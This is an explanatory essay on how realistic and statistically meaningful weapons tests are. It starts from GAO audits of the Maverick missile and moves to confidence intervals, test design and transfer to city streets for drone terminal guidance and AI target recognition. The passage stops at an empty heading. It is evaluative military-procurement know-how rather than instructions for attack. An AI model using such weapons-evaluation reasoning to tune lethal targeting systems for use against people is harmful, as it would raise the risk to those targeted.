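Weapons buyers usually have to rely on field tests rather than benchmark scores. In the 1980s, American government auditors examined such tests closely and returned several times to the imaging-infrared Maverick, a missile that aircraft fire at tanks and other ground vehicles. The pilot finds a target on a thermal image in the cockpit, locks the missile on to it and launches. The missile then follows the target by itself, much as an FPV drone with terminal guidance does after its pilot picks the target.

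Auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, found that tests of the Maverick missile left out many of the conditions it would meet in a European war.

### The Maverick on a familiar range

In 1977 the American armed forces tested an early version at Fort Polk, an army base in Louisiana. GAO's *How Well Do The Military Services Perform Jointly In Combat?* (1984) reports that four pilots flew all the missions and that the testers considered them above average. The pilots made simulated attacks on vehicles in a single area of 1.5 by 2 km. The missile stayed attached to the aircraft, and they called out when they would have launched it.

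Something visible always marked the target area. In one scenario, tanks fired blank rounds just as the pilots were looking for them. In the other, a convoy always drove the same road past burning wrecks in the same six places, and some pilots learned the layout so well that they could pick out unlit wrecks. On the only convoy mission at sunrise, a pilot found the area on his first four passes but failed twice after daybreak, when the fires were harder to see. The tanks didn't manoeuvre or hide under camouflage, although the test plan called for both. The tests included no friendly vehicles and none of the false targets the Air Force expected in European towns.

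The scoring was also generous. On some passes the missile stopped following its target just before the pilot called the launch, but the scorers still credited the pilot with a valid target, meaning an armoured vehicle rather than something such as a wreck or a tree. That may be reasonable in a test of how well pilots choose targets, but as a measure of guidance it counts tracking failures as successes. The test force concluded that the missile had "impressive capabilities", and the Department of Defense used the results to support its decision to develop it.

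A larger operational test followed at five American sites in 1981 and 1982. GAO (1983) found that crews had trained in the areas where they were later tested, and had made as many as fifteen passes in one mission. Only one mission, meant to test countermeasures, took place in reduced visibility.

The crews' familiarity with the ranges probably inflated the rate at which they found valid targets, but it didn't help the missile stay locked on. Good visibility may also have inflated the rate at which the missile kept its lock. In most of these missions, like those at Fort Polk, the missile stayed attached to the aircraft, which had to turn away before reaching the target. Those missions couldn't show the last moments of an approach, when the target's appearance changes fastest. Only 12 live launches in the operational test showed those moments.

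The Maverick missile kept its lock often enough to meet the Air Force's requirement. But one known cause of lost lock, which is still secret, remained at the end of the test despite every attempt to fix it. The Air Force then revised its plans so that pilots would generally not use the missile where that cause was likely to arise. This restriction was sensible, but it means the test results apply only to that narrower use. Deliberate countermeasures could also break the lock, and the Air Force cancelled a live launch that would have tested the missile against them.

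### Hits and valid targets

By the end of these tests the missile had scored 20 direct hits in 26 live launches (77%), including 14 launches from developmental testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Many Battles of Maverick* (1983). The magazine, whose publisher supports the Air Force, blamed guidance for only two of the six failures. It attributed the others to two bad solder joints, an electrical grounding fault and a software coding error. Excluding those four raises the hit rate to 20 in 22 (91%), which is a fairer measure of the guidance, though a pilot would still have had four more missiles fail. The causes are also less certain than the magazine's account implies, because GAO reports that one missile sent back no data and nobody could determine exactly why it failed.

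The hit rate in these launches doesn't measure how often a pilot would aim at the right object. An assistant secretary of the Air Force told Congress that the chance of acquiring a valid target in operational testing was 60 to 80%. If 77% of launches then hit, and the two rates are independent, 46% to 62% of attacks would hit a valid target.

In its 1983 review, GAO compared the rates of finding valid targets across several tests. The public version omits the percentages, which were secret, but shows that the rate rose between the Fort Polk test and a 1978 test in Europe, then fell in the test of 1981–82. The later test used different aircraft and scenarios, so the fall doesn't prove the missile had got worse. Crews met the overall requirement, but their weakest results included missions in which one aircraft found a convoy and passed its location to another.

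Darkness seems to have helped. The 1981–82 results suggested that the missile performed better at night than by day, although the Air Force's test centre rated the chance of choosing a valid target as the same for both. An infrared sensor needs a difference in temperature rather than light, and pilots at Fort Polk said that armour stood out better against the cooler ground at night. Crews thought the older television-guided Maverick did better in the desert by day. The testers moved two launches from day to night because the infrared missile was difficult to use in the planned conditions. So night flights can be the easier part of a test for a heat-seeking weapon, unlike for a drone with an ordinary camera.

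The manufacturer, Hughes, reported a better result in 1985, with 11 direct hits in 11 launches over seven days. The targets included moving tanks and personnel carriers, by day and by night. This is good evidence that the missile could follow moving vehicles. But the Los Angeles Times' *Maverick Makes Perfect Score* reports that the programme included more tests than Hughes disclosed and that the overall success rate was secret, so the true rate may have been below 100%.

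The plan for this follow-on testing also addressed one of the auditors' main criticisms. Crews were to train and test on separate ranges if possible, and otherwise at separate sites. They would fly only two valid passes per mission, from directions at least 90 degrees apart.

### The Maverick and other guided weapons in combat

The Air Force rejected the charge that its tests were too easy. It told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots in a war would also fly over the same areas repeatedly, with detailed briefings on what to look for. The Maverick's programme director added that there would be plenty of targets. These assumptions were reasonable for the war the Air Force was planning for, in which thousands of Soviet armoured vehicles would advance through Europe, but they would not hold for a pilot sent to find three vehicles in an unfamiliar district.

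The magazine also cited the television-guided Maverick, which had scored 87 direct hits in 100 combat launches, most of them by Israel. So a guided weapon can do well in combat when conditions suit it. The Maverick worked only in daylight and with good contrast, and pilots presumably held their fire when they couldn't see a target.

The Gulf War of 1991 tested guided weapons on a much larger scale. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that clouds, haze, humidity, smoke and dust made it harder, and sometimes impossible, for F-16 fighters to use guided weapons such as the Maverick. General Dynamics, which made the F-16, had claimed that it could carry out its missions in any weather, by day or night. The tests of 1981–82 had barely covered poor visibility, although crews had already acquired fewer targets in them as humidity rose.

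Iraqi air defences indirectly made these problems worse. To avoid guns and portable missiles, pilots attacked from medium and high altitudes, where they saw less detail and had more cloud and haze between them and their targets. Some couldn't tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether it had already been destroyed, according to the summary of GAO's findings in LegiStorm's *Operation Desert Storm Air War*. In the Maverick's operational test, by contrast, the Air Force told pilots to fly as if there were air defences but simulated none. Defence officials doubted that aircraft using those flight paths would survive a real war.

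GAO could not calculate a precise probability of destroying a target for most munitions, partly because aircraft often used several kinds against the same target. Its findings are therefore better evidence of which conditions hurt the Maverick's performance than of how far the missile's hit rate fell.

The figures for the F-117 stealth aircraft, which dropped laser-guided bombs, are clearer. The Department of Defense reported that 80% of the bombs hit, while the auditors put the chance that a planned strike would hit at between 41% and 60%. Much of this gap arises because the department counted only bombs that were dropped, while the auditors counted all planned strikes. An F-117 had a 75% chance of releasing a bomb on a scheduled mission, and 80% of 75% is 60%, the top of the auditors' range. About a third of the reported hits also lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data,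 and removing them lowers the figure to about 40%. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the bombs' guidance worked worse in combat than in tests.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* disputed the auditors' conclusions, accusing them of giving the impression that stealth aircraft and precision weapons had done no better than older, cheaper ones. That dispute is mostly about value for money, and even the auditors called the F-117's lower hit rate highly effective. But the Gulf War was itself a fairly easy test, because the terrain and climate generally suited air attacks, the coalition had nearly six months to prepare, and Iraq used few if any electronic countermeasures.

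### Problems beyond the Maverick

The auditors found similar weaknesses in tests of other weapons. In *Weapons Testing*, Chelimsky (1988) told a congressional panel about the operational testing of six systems, including a cruise missile, a remotely piloted aircraft and the Maverick. All six tests put too little realistic stress on the equipment. In some, the targets were hotter, slower, more likely to be stationary or less likely to be camouflaged than defence sources expected in combat.

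In four of the six cases, the operators were also not typical users, mostly because they were more skilled or experienced. Testers called them "golden crews". One crew telephoned the target area to get weather data, which would hardly be possible in a war. In another case, a contractor's employee entered the crew area during a mission and gave advice.

In some tests, analysts also removed valid data from their calculations or lowered the required performance after the data had come in, which often made a system appear to meet its requirements. A reader who knows that a test took place in clear weather can be cautious about fog, but can't correct for failures that the report leaves out.

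Chelimsky concluded that estimates of performance from these tests "tend to be biased upward". She gave no figure for the bias because nobody had measured how the systems performed under more realistic stress. Her findings apply only to major conventional weapons that had reached a full-production decision by the end of the 1987 fiscal year. She chose the six systems from ten that met the study's criteria.

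GAO's *Weapon Performance* (1986) had made a wider count two years earlier. It identified 32 cases of unrealistic testing in reports published since 1970, 22 from GAO's own reports and 10 from those of other organisations. It also found 41 cases in which officials approved production before operational testing had started or finished. The problems kept recurring, but we can't tell from these counts what share of all tests had them, because auditors tend to investigate programmes that have already raised concerns.

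### Why testers settle for easy conditions

Safety is the hardest constraint to avoid. Peacetime flying rules limit how far pilots can practise attacks in fog or low cloud. The Maverick's developers planned to study bad weather from a tower instead, but gave up after three months of work produced data too poor to use. But safety doesn't explain every omission. The pilots at Fort Polk never released a missile, so friendly vehicles could have driven among the targets without risk of being hit by one.

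Another reason is that few places allow live firing, so the Maverick was tested on small ranges that crews soon got to know. The Air Force partly made up for this by having aircraft approach from further away and from different directions, and by using much larger areas for tests in which the missile stayed on the aircraft.

Deadlines also narrow a test. The Pentagon set up the Fort Polk test in November 1976 and wanted partial results by mid-March and a final report by August. In 1981–82, the Air Force combined the operational test with developmental testing, which saves time. But the missile was still changing and went back to the manufacturer for repairs during the operational test, so defence officials found the results very difficult to assess.

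Acting on a bad test result becomes expensive once production has begun. The Army began limited production of the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, before it had operational test results. The programme had cost over a billion dollars by the time it was cancelled.

The people who run a test may also want the weapon to pass. In 1984, GAO pointed out that the office in charge of tests involving several services reported to the Pentagon's weapons developers. The services themselves ran the tests and wrote the reports. This can affect results even if nobody cheats, because a test involves many small decisions about which attempts to count. At Fort Polk, the pilots controlled the video system that recorded whether they had chosen valid targets. Of the passes that testers left out of the results, 30% were excluded because of video failure. The auditors had no proof that pilots had caused any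 of these failures, but pointed out that the pilots had the opportunity.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

Congress responded in September 1983 with a law creating a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian who would report to both the defence secretary and Congress. Members worried that the services were not testing weapons thoroughly or realistically and that Congress was not getting complete and accurate results. Until then, one Pentagon official had overseen both developmental and operational testing. The new office opened in 1984, and its first permanent director started in April 1985.

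Independent oversight did not solve the problem quickly. The new office judged the testing adequate in all six cases Chelimsky described, but the evidence did not support that judgement in five of them. For example, the office told Congress that the Maverick's tests were adequate, even though other parts of the Pentagon had raised serious concerns about them. The auditors also found several statements by the office that overstated how well weapons performed, and none that understated it.

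The office did sometimes resist a service's plans. It found an Army helicopter system effective in only one of its three planned roles, and the Pentagon bought 179 instead of the 578 the Army wanted. Three other Pentagon offices also criticized the system, so it is unclear how much the new office's view influenced the purchase. The study did not measure whether testing had improved since the office's creation.

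### What easy tests are good for

Easy conditions make faults easier to find. When a missile misses a single tank in clear weather, engineers can rule out fog and passing traffic and look for a fault in the missile, such as a bad solder joint.

Controlled conditions also make product comparisons fairer, as in the Ukrainian trial of September 2026. Easy tests are a cheap way to reject bad designs. A weapon that often misses in the open will probably do no better among trees and traffic, so there is little reason to pay for the harder test until the developer fixes it.

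A weapon that passes an easy test may still fail a hard one. The Air Force said that it made the Maverick's tests more complex and realistic as the programme went on, which is a sound approach if the tests eventually include the difficult conditions. Repeating an easy test is no substitute for testing in those conditions, and the results may become misleading as people get used to the range. The Maverick's pilots learned where to look, and a developer who adjusts tracking software after every attempt on one range could end up with software that works better there than elsewhere.

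Success in an easy test can even lead officials to skip a harder one. At Fort Polk, planners had intended to fly six missions with F-4 aircraft carrying a separate infrared sensor. This was one of the main ways the Air Force hoped to use the Maverick when pilots couldn't see cues on the ground. The Pentagon's research director cancelled the missions, partly because they would have required an expensive move to another site and partly, according to GAO, because pilots of the other aircraft had found the missile so easy to use.

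## What can a handful of trial runs prove?

A realistic test can still prove little if it has too few runs. The Maverick's operational test of 1981–82 included 12 live launches, and each team in the Ukrainian trial of September 2026 had at most three attempts. With so few runs, luck alone can make a mediocre system look excellent. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range of true hit rates that fit the result reasonably well. The true hit rate is the share of attempts that would hit if testers repeated the test indefinitely.

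### From a hit rate to an interval

According to RBC-Ukraine (2025), the first ten launches with the TFL-1 module all hit their targets. But a drone that sometimes misses can also hit ten times in a row. The chance of this is 35% if its true hit rate is 90%, 11% if the rate is 80%, and 1 in 1,024 if the rate is 50%.

The lower end of the interval is the true rate at which ten straight hits become too unlikely to accept. For the usual two-sided 95% interval, statisticians allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so they solve

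$$p^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.69$$

The ten hits are therefore good evidence that the true rate was above 69% in the conditions of that test, but they can't distinguish a rate of 75% from one of 99%. The "95%" means that the method produces an interval containing the true rate in at least 95% of tests.

*Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory report, tabulates lower limits from this method, known as Clopper-Pearson. The table below applies the method to some results from earlier sections and, for comparison, to 50 hits in 100.

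| Result | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hits in 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| 10 in 10 (TFL-1, first launches) | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 5 in 14 (HX-2, Ukraine) | 36% | 13% to 65% |
| 15 in 17 (HX-2, Lithuania) | 88% | 64% to 99% |
| 50 in 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |

Even a hundred runs leave a range of 20 percentage points, and halving that range takes about four times as many runs.

Other methods give somewhat narrower intervals. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its intervals often contain the true rate more than 95% of the time. For 40 runs or fewer, they recommend the Jeffreys or Wilson interval. The Jeffreys interval raises the lower limit for ten hits in ten to 78%. The Wilson interval for two hits in three is 21% to 94%, which is still too wide to be much use.

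Their strongest warning concerns the formula in most textbooks:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed hit rate and *n* is the number of runs. After ten hits in ten runs, the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though ten launches can't prove that the drone never misses.

A small test can still reveal a large difference. By Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, a gap as large as the reported one would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the HX-2 had the same true hit rate in Lithuania and Ukraine. Luck is a poor explanation for the drop, but the cause can't be determined from the counts.

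### How many runs a claim needs

Testers can also do the calculation before the first flight, to find out how many runs they need. Suppose a buyer wants to show with 95% confidence that a drone hits at least 95% of the time. The buyer doesn't mind if the drone is better than that, so the whole 5% chance of error can go to the lower end. If every run hits, the buyer needs the smallest *n* for which

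$$0.95^n \le 0.05$$

With 58 runs the left side is 0.051, and with 59 it is 0.048, so supporting the claim takes 59 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to 93. Collins calculates that a claim of at least 90% takes only 29 runs without a failure, or 46 with one. For General Breuer's statement that Virtus and the HX-2 had each shown a probability above 90% to meet this standard, each drone would need at least 29 straight hits.

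The first percentage in such a claim is the drone's reliability, and the second is the level of confidence the evidence supports. They are easy to confuse. Even the summary of Collins's report swaps them, giving 29 runs as enough for 95% reliability with 90% confidence, but that takes 45 runs.

A strict rule also rejects good products. A drone with a true hit rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 runs without a miss. A test's power is the chance that a good enough system will pass it. DOT&E (2010), a memo from the Pentagon's operational test office, recommends using both power and confidence to decide "how much testing is enough?", so that officials can weigh the cost of more runs against the certainty they would gain. A later memo, DOT&E (2013), adds that no single method suits every test but that power and confidence remain the chief tools. The *OT Analysis Handbook* (2020)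 from OPTEVFOR, the US Navy's test organisation, similarly places the sample-size calculation under test design, before any data exist.

### Two hits in at most three attempts

In the Ukrainian trial, a team could pass in three ways. It could hit on its first two attempts, with probability $p^2$. Or it could miss either the first or the second attempt and hit on the other two, each with probability $p^2(1-p)$. The chance of passing is the sum:

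$$p^2 + 2p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A team that stops after two straight hits has the same chance of passing as one that flies a third time anyway.

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 97% |

One pass is weak evidence about one company's product. It shows with 95% confidence only that the true hit rate is above about 14%. CSIS reported a similar success rate for most cheap FPV missions without guidance, although those were combat missions and probably harder.

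Six passes in seven tell a reader more about the entrants as a group. If every company had the same true hit rate, the rate that best fits this result is the one that gives a six-in-seven chance of passing:

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 = \tfrac{6}{7}, \qquad p \approx 0.76$$

The pass rate also comes from a small count, so it is uncertain. For six passes in seven, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 42% to 99.6%, which corresponds to hit rates of about 0.45 to 0.96.

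This range depends on three assumptions: all the companies have the same hit rate, every attempt is equally difficult, and the attempts are independent. The first is almost certainly false. If four companies had a true hit rate of 95% and the other three had 60%, the expected number of passes would be 5.9, compared with 6.0 if all seven had 76%. The announced result fits both cases about equally well, but in the first case a buyer would want to know which products were weaker.

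The organisers could have narrowed the range without more flights by publishing the number of hits. For example, 16 hits in 21 attempts would also suggest a rate of 76%, but with an interval of 53% to 92% if the companies were equally good. Listing each company's hits and attempts would be better still, because it would show how much the companies differed.

### A filter for procurement

The organisers could fairly reply that they never meant to estimate a hit rate. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said it needed such testing to buy the most effective products as quickly as possible, and a pass rule can serve as a quick filter. An important strength of requiring two hits in three as a filter is that a system with a 90% hit rate will almost always pass.

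A system with a 50% hit rate passes the Ukrainian rule half the time. A longer test would be much better at rejecting such systems. The table compares the Ukrainian rule with a stricter one that requires eight hits in ten. The last column assumes that half the entrants hit 50% of the time and the other half hit 90% of the time.

| Rule | 50% system passes | 90% system passes | Share of passing systems that hit only 50% of the time |
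|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hits in 3 | 50% | 97% | 34% |
| 8 hits in 10 | 5% | 93% | 6% |

For seven companies, the longer test would take up to 70 flights instead of 21. A country at war may reasonably prefer the shorter test, since delay also leads to deaths and the ministry can stop buying a product that does badly at the front. But that safeguard works only if units report hits and misses for each product, which is difficult when jamming cuts off the video before impact.

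Someone reading that a product passed should therefore treat it as worth buying in small numbers and watching closely.

### Runs that resemble each other

The calculations so far treat every run as a separate piece of evidence. But runs on the same morning share the light, the wind, the driver and often the drone's software version, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians describe this with a within-block correlation, $\rho$ (the Greek letter rho). A block is a group of runs made under shared conditions, such as one day's flights. The correlation is 0 if runs in the same block are no more alike than runs in different blocks, and 1 if all the runs in a block always have the same result. For *n* runs in blocks of *m*, the equivalent number of independent runs is

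$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Thirty runs in three blocks of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, are therefore worth

$$\frac{30}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} = \frac{30}{3.7} \approx 8$$

independent runs. The uncertainty in the hit rate is nearly twice what a tester would calculate by treating all 30 as independent.

Ordinary changes in weather could produce a correlation of 0.3. A drone that hits 95% of the time on clear days and 45% on hazy ones, with both equally common, would have an average hit rate of 70% and a correlation of about 0.3 between runs on the same day. A tester who flies on three days has a one-in-eight chance of getting three clear ones, and might then record 28 hits in 30 runs. The usual calculation would put the lower limit for the hit rate at 78%, well above the true average.

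More flights on the same three days would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.3, three days of flights can never be worth more than ten independent runs (3 ÷ 0.3), however many flights each day contains. If the tester spread the 30 flights over 15 days, two a day, they would be worth about 23 independent runs.

Correlation also affects the two-in-three rule. The drone in this example would have a 78% chance of passing if each attempt took place on a different, randomly chosen day. If all three took place on the same day, the chance would be 71%, because the drone would nearly always pass on a clear day but would fail more often than not on a hazy one. If all seven Ukrainian teams flew in similar weather, their results are not fully independent, and the range of 0.45 to 0.96 is too narrow as a guide to other weather.

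Same-day runs are much less of a problem for a buyer who only wants to know how the drone performs in that day's conditions. AFOTEC (2009), a briefing from the US Air Force's operational test centre, points out that a proper test against a pass mark covers only one condition, because mixing several leaves unexplained variation in the results. But testing each condition separately quickly becomes expensive. A buyer who wanted 59 runs for every combination of day or dusk, empty road or traffic, and slow or fast target would need 472 runs to cover all eight combinations.

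Testers can reduce this number by planning which conditions to change together. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, recommends testing combinations of conditions, or a carefully chosen fraction of them, and using a statistical model to estimate the effect of each condition from all the runs. In simulated tests of target-recognition software, this approach gave more accurate and efficient results than changing one condition at a time. In its 2010 memo, DOT&E also asks testers to vary conditions according to a plan. But a tester who flies only some combinations must make assumptions about the rest, for example that dusk and traffic together are no worse than their separate effects would suggest.

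### Errors that did not happen

Small trials are especially weak evidence about rare errors. Suppose that all seven Ukrainian teams used all three attempts and nobody hit the wrong object. (The ministry did not publish a count of wrong hits.) The highest wrong-target rate, *w*, that fits 21 clean runs with 95% confidence comes from

$$(1-w)^{21} = 0.05, \qquad w \approx 0.13$$

Even a perfect record would therefore be compatible with a wrong-target rate of up to about one run in eight. This limit assumes the seven products share the same rate. For a single company with three clean runs, the limit is 63%.

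This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs. Showing that the wrong-target rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a wrong hit, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The textbook formula is also misleading here because it gives an interval of 0% to 0% after any number of clean runs. It can fail when errors occur, too. Brown and colleagues found that if the true rate is 0.5%, the formula's 95% interval contains that rate in only 79% of 592-run tests.

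The upper limit on the chance of a target switch during an approach stays at 13% even if a tester counts lookalikes instead of runs. If each of the 21 runs took the drone past five lookalikes, there would be 105 chances for a switch, and if none occurred, the upper limit would be 2.8% per lookalike. But each approach would include five of those chances, so the limit for the whole approach would still be 13%.

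The number of lookalikes also matters because it can serve as the denominator of an error rate. Higdon describes a false-alarm rate for recognition software that divides false alarms by the number of objects the software could have mistaken for the target. A tester could measure target switches the same way, as switches per lookalike encountered. A range with only one vehicle has no lookalikes, so the rate there would be zero divided by zero even after 3,000 more runs.

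## How can results from a test range be carried over to a city street?

To apply test-range results to a city street, testers have to find out which features of the street affect the software, measure those features in both places, and fly tests under enough combinations of them to see how the hit rate changes.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that testers who use only ideal conditions may overestimate what a system can do. It treats the realism of each run separately from coverage, which is the range of conditions across all runs. Repeating one very realistic run fifty times still covers only one condition.

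### Measuring the conditions

The guidebook lists weather, terrain, enemy action and clutter such as vehicles, pedestrians and wildlife among the factors that can matter. These could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways, too many to test. For a drone that follows one vehicle by camera, research on trackers suggests a much shorter list: how long the target is hidden, how many lookalikes are near it, how fast it moves across the image, and how strongly it contrasts with the background.

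Testers should record these as numbers for every run, because a label such as "urban" can describe both a mock village with six concrete houses and one truck and a junction with forty cars. A reader told only that a drone hit 85% of its targets in "urban terrain" can't tell which kind of scene it was tested in.

A test record is more useful if it gives the longest time the target was hidden as well as the total. The error in a tracker's prediction can grow faster than the time out of sight, so three separate one-second gaps can be much easier to handle than a single three-second gap.

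Higdon recommended this kind of detailed record for tests of target-recognition software. He found that image archives often described little more than the target's type, its state and its general surroundings, even though earlier research had shown that the strength of the target's signal relative to the clutter was a good predictor of such software's performance. He also advised testers to record conditions they can't control, such as the direction from which the sensor sees the target. The effect of an unrecorded condition looks like random noise and makes the results less certain.

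Researchers can also use measurements to compare the range with a street where nobody has flown an attack. They can film ordinary traffic from above, track a sample of vans by hand, and record when each one is hidden and how many similar vehicles come near it. If vans on the street are typically hidden for four seconds and the target on the range was never hidden for more than one, the range result doesn't show how reliable the guidance would be on that street.

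### Changing several conditions at once

According to Higdon, people testing target recognition commonly started from a baseline, changed one factor, and returned to the baseline before changing the next. This method is easy to organise and shows the effect of each factor alone, but it leaves out combinations of factors, which are common on a busy street.

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen factors. In Higdon's example, which uses invented figures, software has to detect a tank. The turret may be turned, the tank may be camouflaged, and a revetment (a man-made barrier) may partly hide it.

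| Turret turned | Camouflage | Revetment | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 90% |
| Yes | No | No | 85% |
| No | Yes | No | 85% |
| No | No | Yes | 85% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 73% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 64% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 54% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 19% |

A tester who changes one factor at a time sees only the first four rows. Each factor on its own lowers the figure by five percentage points, so the tester might expect 75% with all three, when the true figure is 19%.

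Higdon chose these numbers himself, so they don't show that real software collapses this way. In the tests by Borne and colleagues, the loss from occlusion and slow processing together was about the sum of the losses from each alone. Testers can't tell which pattern applies to a particular product until they test the combinations.

A factorial design also gets more information from each run. Suppose a tester has 80 runs. If the tester changes one factor at a time, each of the four conditions gets 20 runs, so measuring the effect of camouflage means comparing 20 runs with 20. In a factorial design, each of the eight combinations gets 10 runs. Half of all runs include camouflage, so the tester can compare 40 runs with 40, and can use the same 80 runs to make equally large comparisons for the turret and the revetment. Changing one factor at a time would take 160 runs to compare 40 with 40.

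The drawback is that each two-level factor doubles the number of combinations, so seven factors make 128. Testers can fly a carefully chosen fraction of these, but they lose information. Sixteen results can't separate the 28 effects of seven factors and their 21 pairs, so some pairs will remain mixed up with others. Higdon's suggestion that 16 combinations would be enough to estimate all these effects is therefore too optimistic.

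Higdon also proposed testing in stages, with a small first round to identify factors that make little difference and later rounds to examine the rest more closely. In his example with seven factors, the stages add up to 63 conditions, counting repeats, while testing every combination of the factors at five levels each would take more than 78,000. The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends building each round of tests on the results of the last. However, the first round may discard a factor that matters mainly in combination with another. For instance, lookalikes might seem to make little difference if the target was rarely hidden in that round.

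### Estimating combined effects

Logistic regression turns the hits and misses from all the runs into one formula for the chance of a hit. It works with odds, the chance of a hit divided by the chance of a miss. A hit rate of 90% means odds of 9, or nine hits for every miss. Each condition multiplies the odds, which keeps every predicted chance between 0% and 100%.

For a target that is hidden for *s* seconds and has *n* lookalikes nearby, the formula could be

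$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = b_0 + b_1 s + b_2 n + b_3 sn$$

Here *p* is the chance of a hit and ln is the natural logarithm. A computer finds the values of *b* that best fit the results. $b_0$ gives the odds of a hit when the target is always visible and has no lookalikes. $b_1$ describes the effect of each second the target is hidden, and $b_2$ describes the effect of each lookalike. $b_3$ describes how much worse hiding and lookalikes are together than their separate effects would suggest.

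As an invented example, suppose the odds of a hit start at 9 to 1. Each second the target is hidden halves the odds, each lookalike multiplies them by 0.8, and the last term multiplies them by 0.9 per lookalike per second hidden. The drone then hits 69% of the time when the target is hidden for two seconds, 82% of the time with three lookalikes, and 38% of the time with both. Without the last term, the formula would give 54% for both.

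Testers can estimate that last term only from runs that combine the two difficulties. If they change one condition at a time, either *s* or *n* is zero in every run, so *sn* is always zero and the results contain no information about $b_3$. The method therefore can't correct for a poor test design. A regression on the first four rows of Higdon's table would predict 69% with all three factors present, still far above 19%.

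Flying a fraction of the combinations helps, but may not be enough. If the four conditions flown are the baseline and the three pairs of factors, a regression without interaction terms would predict about 44% for all three factors together. If the street is likely to contain the worst combination, testers should fly that combination instead of relying on the regression.

The formula also produces a hit rate for conditions far outside the test. For example, a regression based on gaps of up to three seconds will produce one for a ten-second gap, but no test run supports that number.

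### Reweighting a result for the street

Once testers have a hit rate for each condition, they can work out the overall rate for a different mix of conditions. They multiply each hit rate by the share of missions in that condition and add up the results. In the example below, the drone's hit rate for each condition is the same in both places.

| Condition | Hit rate | Share of range runs | Share of field missions |
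|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 0.9 | 90% | 30% |
| Partial occlusion | 0.6 | 10% | 40% |
| Crowded traffic | 0.3 | 0% | 30% |
| **Overall hit rate** | | **0.87** | **0.60** |

The two overall rates are

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.87$$

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.60$$

In this example, a manufacturer could truthfully advertise an 87% hit rate for a drone that would hit 60% of the time in the field. The range had no traffic, so the hit rate in crowded traffic must be measured separately and fairly precisely. If that test produced 3 hits in 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for crowded traffic would alone allow an overall hit rate anywhere from 53% to 71%.

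The mix of conditions in the field is often uncertain too. If 60% of missions took place in crowded traffic, 30% with partial occlusion and 10% in the open, the overall hit rate would be 0.45. If a report gives the hit rate for each condition, readers can calculate the overall rate for their own mix.

Reweighting assumes that a condition is equally hard in both places, which is another reason to measure conditions. If "crowded traffic" meant five cars at walking pace in the test but fifty cars at a junction in the field, the test rate of 0.3 is probably too high for the field, and no choice of weights will correct it.

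The method fails completely for a condition that nobody has tested. Suppose 30% of missions fall in an untested condition and the drone hits 90% of the time in the rest. The tested missions contribute 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to the overall rate. The untested ones could all miss or all hit, so

$$0.63 \le \text{overall hit rate} \le 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.93$$

A thousand more runs in the tested conditions would not narrow this range, but an assumption about the untested condition might. If that condition is crowded traffic, we can reasonably assume it is no easier than the tested conditions, which lowers the upper limit to 0.90. The lower limit, which matters more to a cautious buyer, stays at 0.63.

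The same calculation gives a more worrying range for wrong hits. If 1% of attempts in the tested conditions hit the wrong object, the overall rate of wrong hits could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%.

### Unfamiliar sites and targets

Software can do well in a test because its training data included the same place or vehicles. Evaluators check for this with held-out data, which the developers never see. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a common practice of reserving 10 to 30 percent of the available data for testing, and advises checking that the reserved part is statistically similar to the rest.

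If developers film one street for a day and reserve a random fifth of the images for testing, those images show the same shop fronts and parked cars as the training images. A good score shows that the software has not merely memorised the images it was trained on and can handle new pictures of a familiar street. To learn how it would do on another street, evaluators have to test it at a site that was left out of training entirely.

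The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that evaluators keep from the developers. The set must include both unfamiliar examples and ones that resemble the training data, and allow for erroneous inputs.

The idea of keeping test data secret is older than current AI. *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development* (He, Fu and Fu, 2023) describes how evaluators of radar software, following the approach of the MSTAR programme, give developers some of the images taken under standard conditions and keep those taken under harder, extended conditions secret for the test. But a secret test set can cover as narrow a range of conditions as a public one.

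In a flight test, a held-out site is a place where neither the developers nor the pilots have flown or filmed. Testing at such a site would have prevented the Maverick crews from learning the range beforehand. Unfamiliar targets could be vehicle models, colours or loads that don't appear in the training data. Several sites are much better than one, because many flights over a single new street show only how the drone performs on that street.

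### Freezing the software

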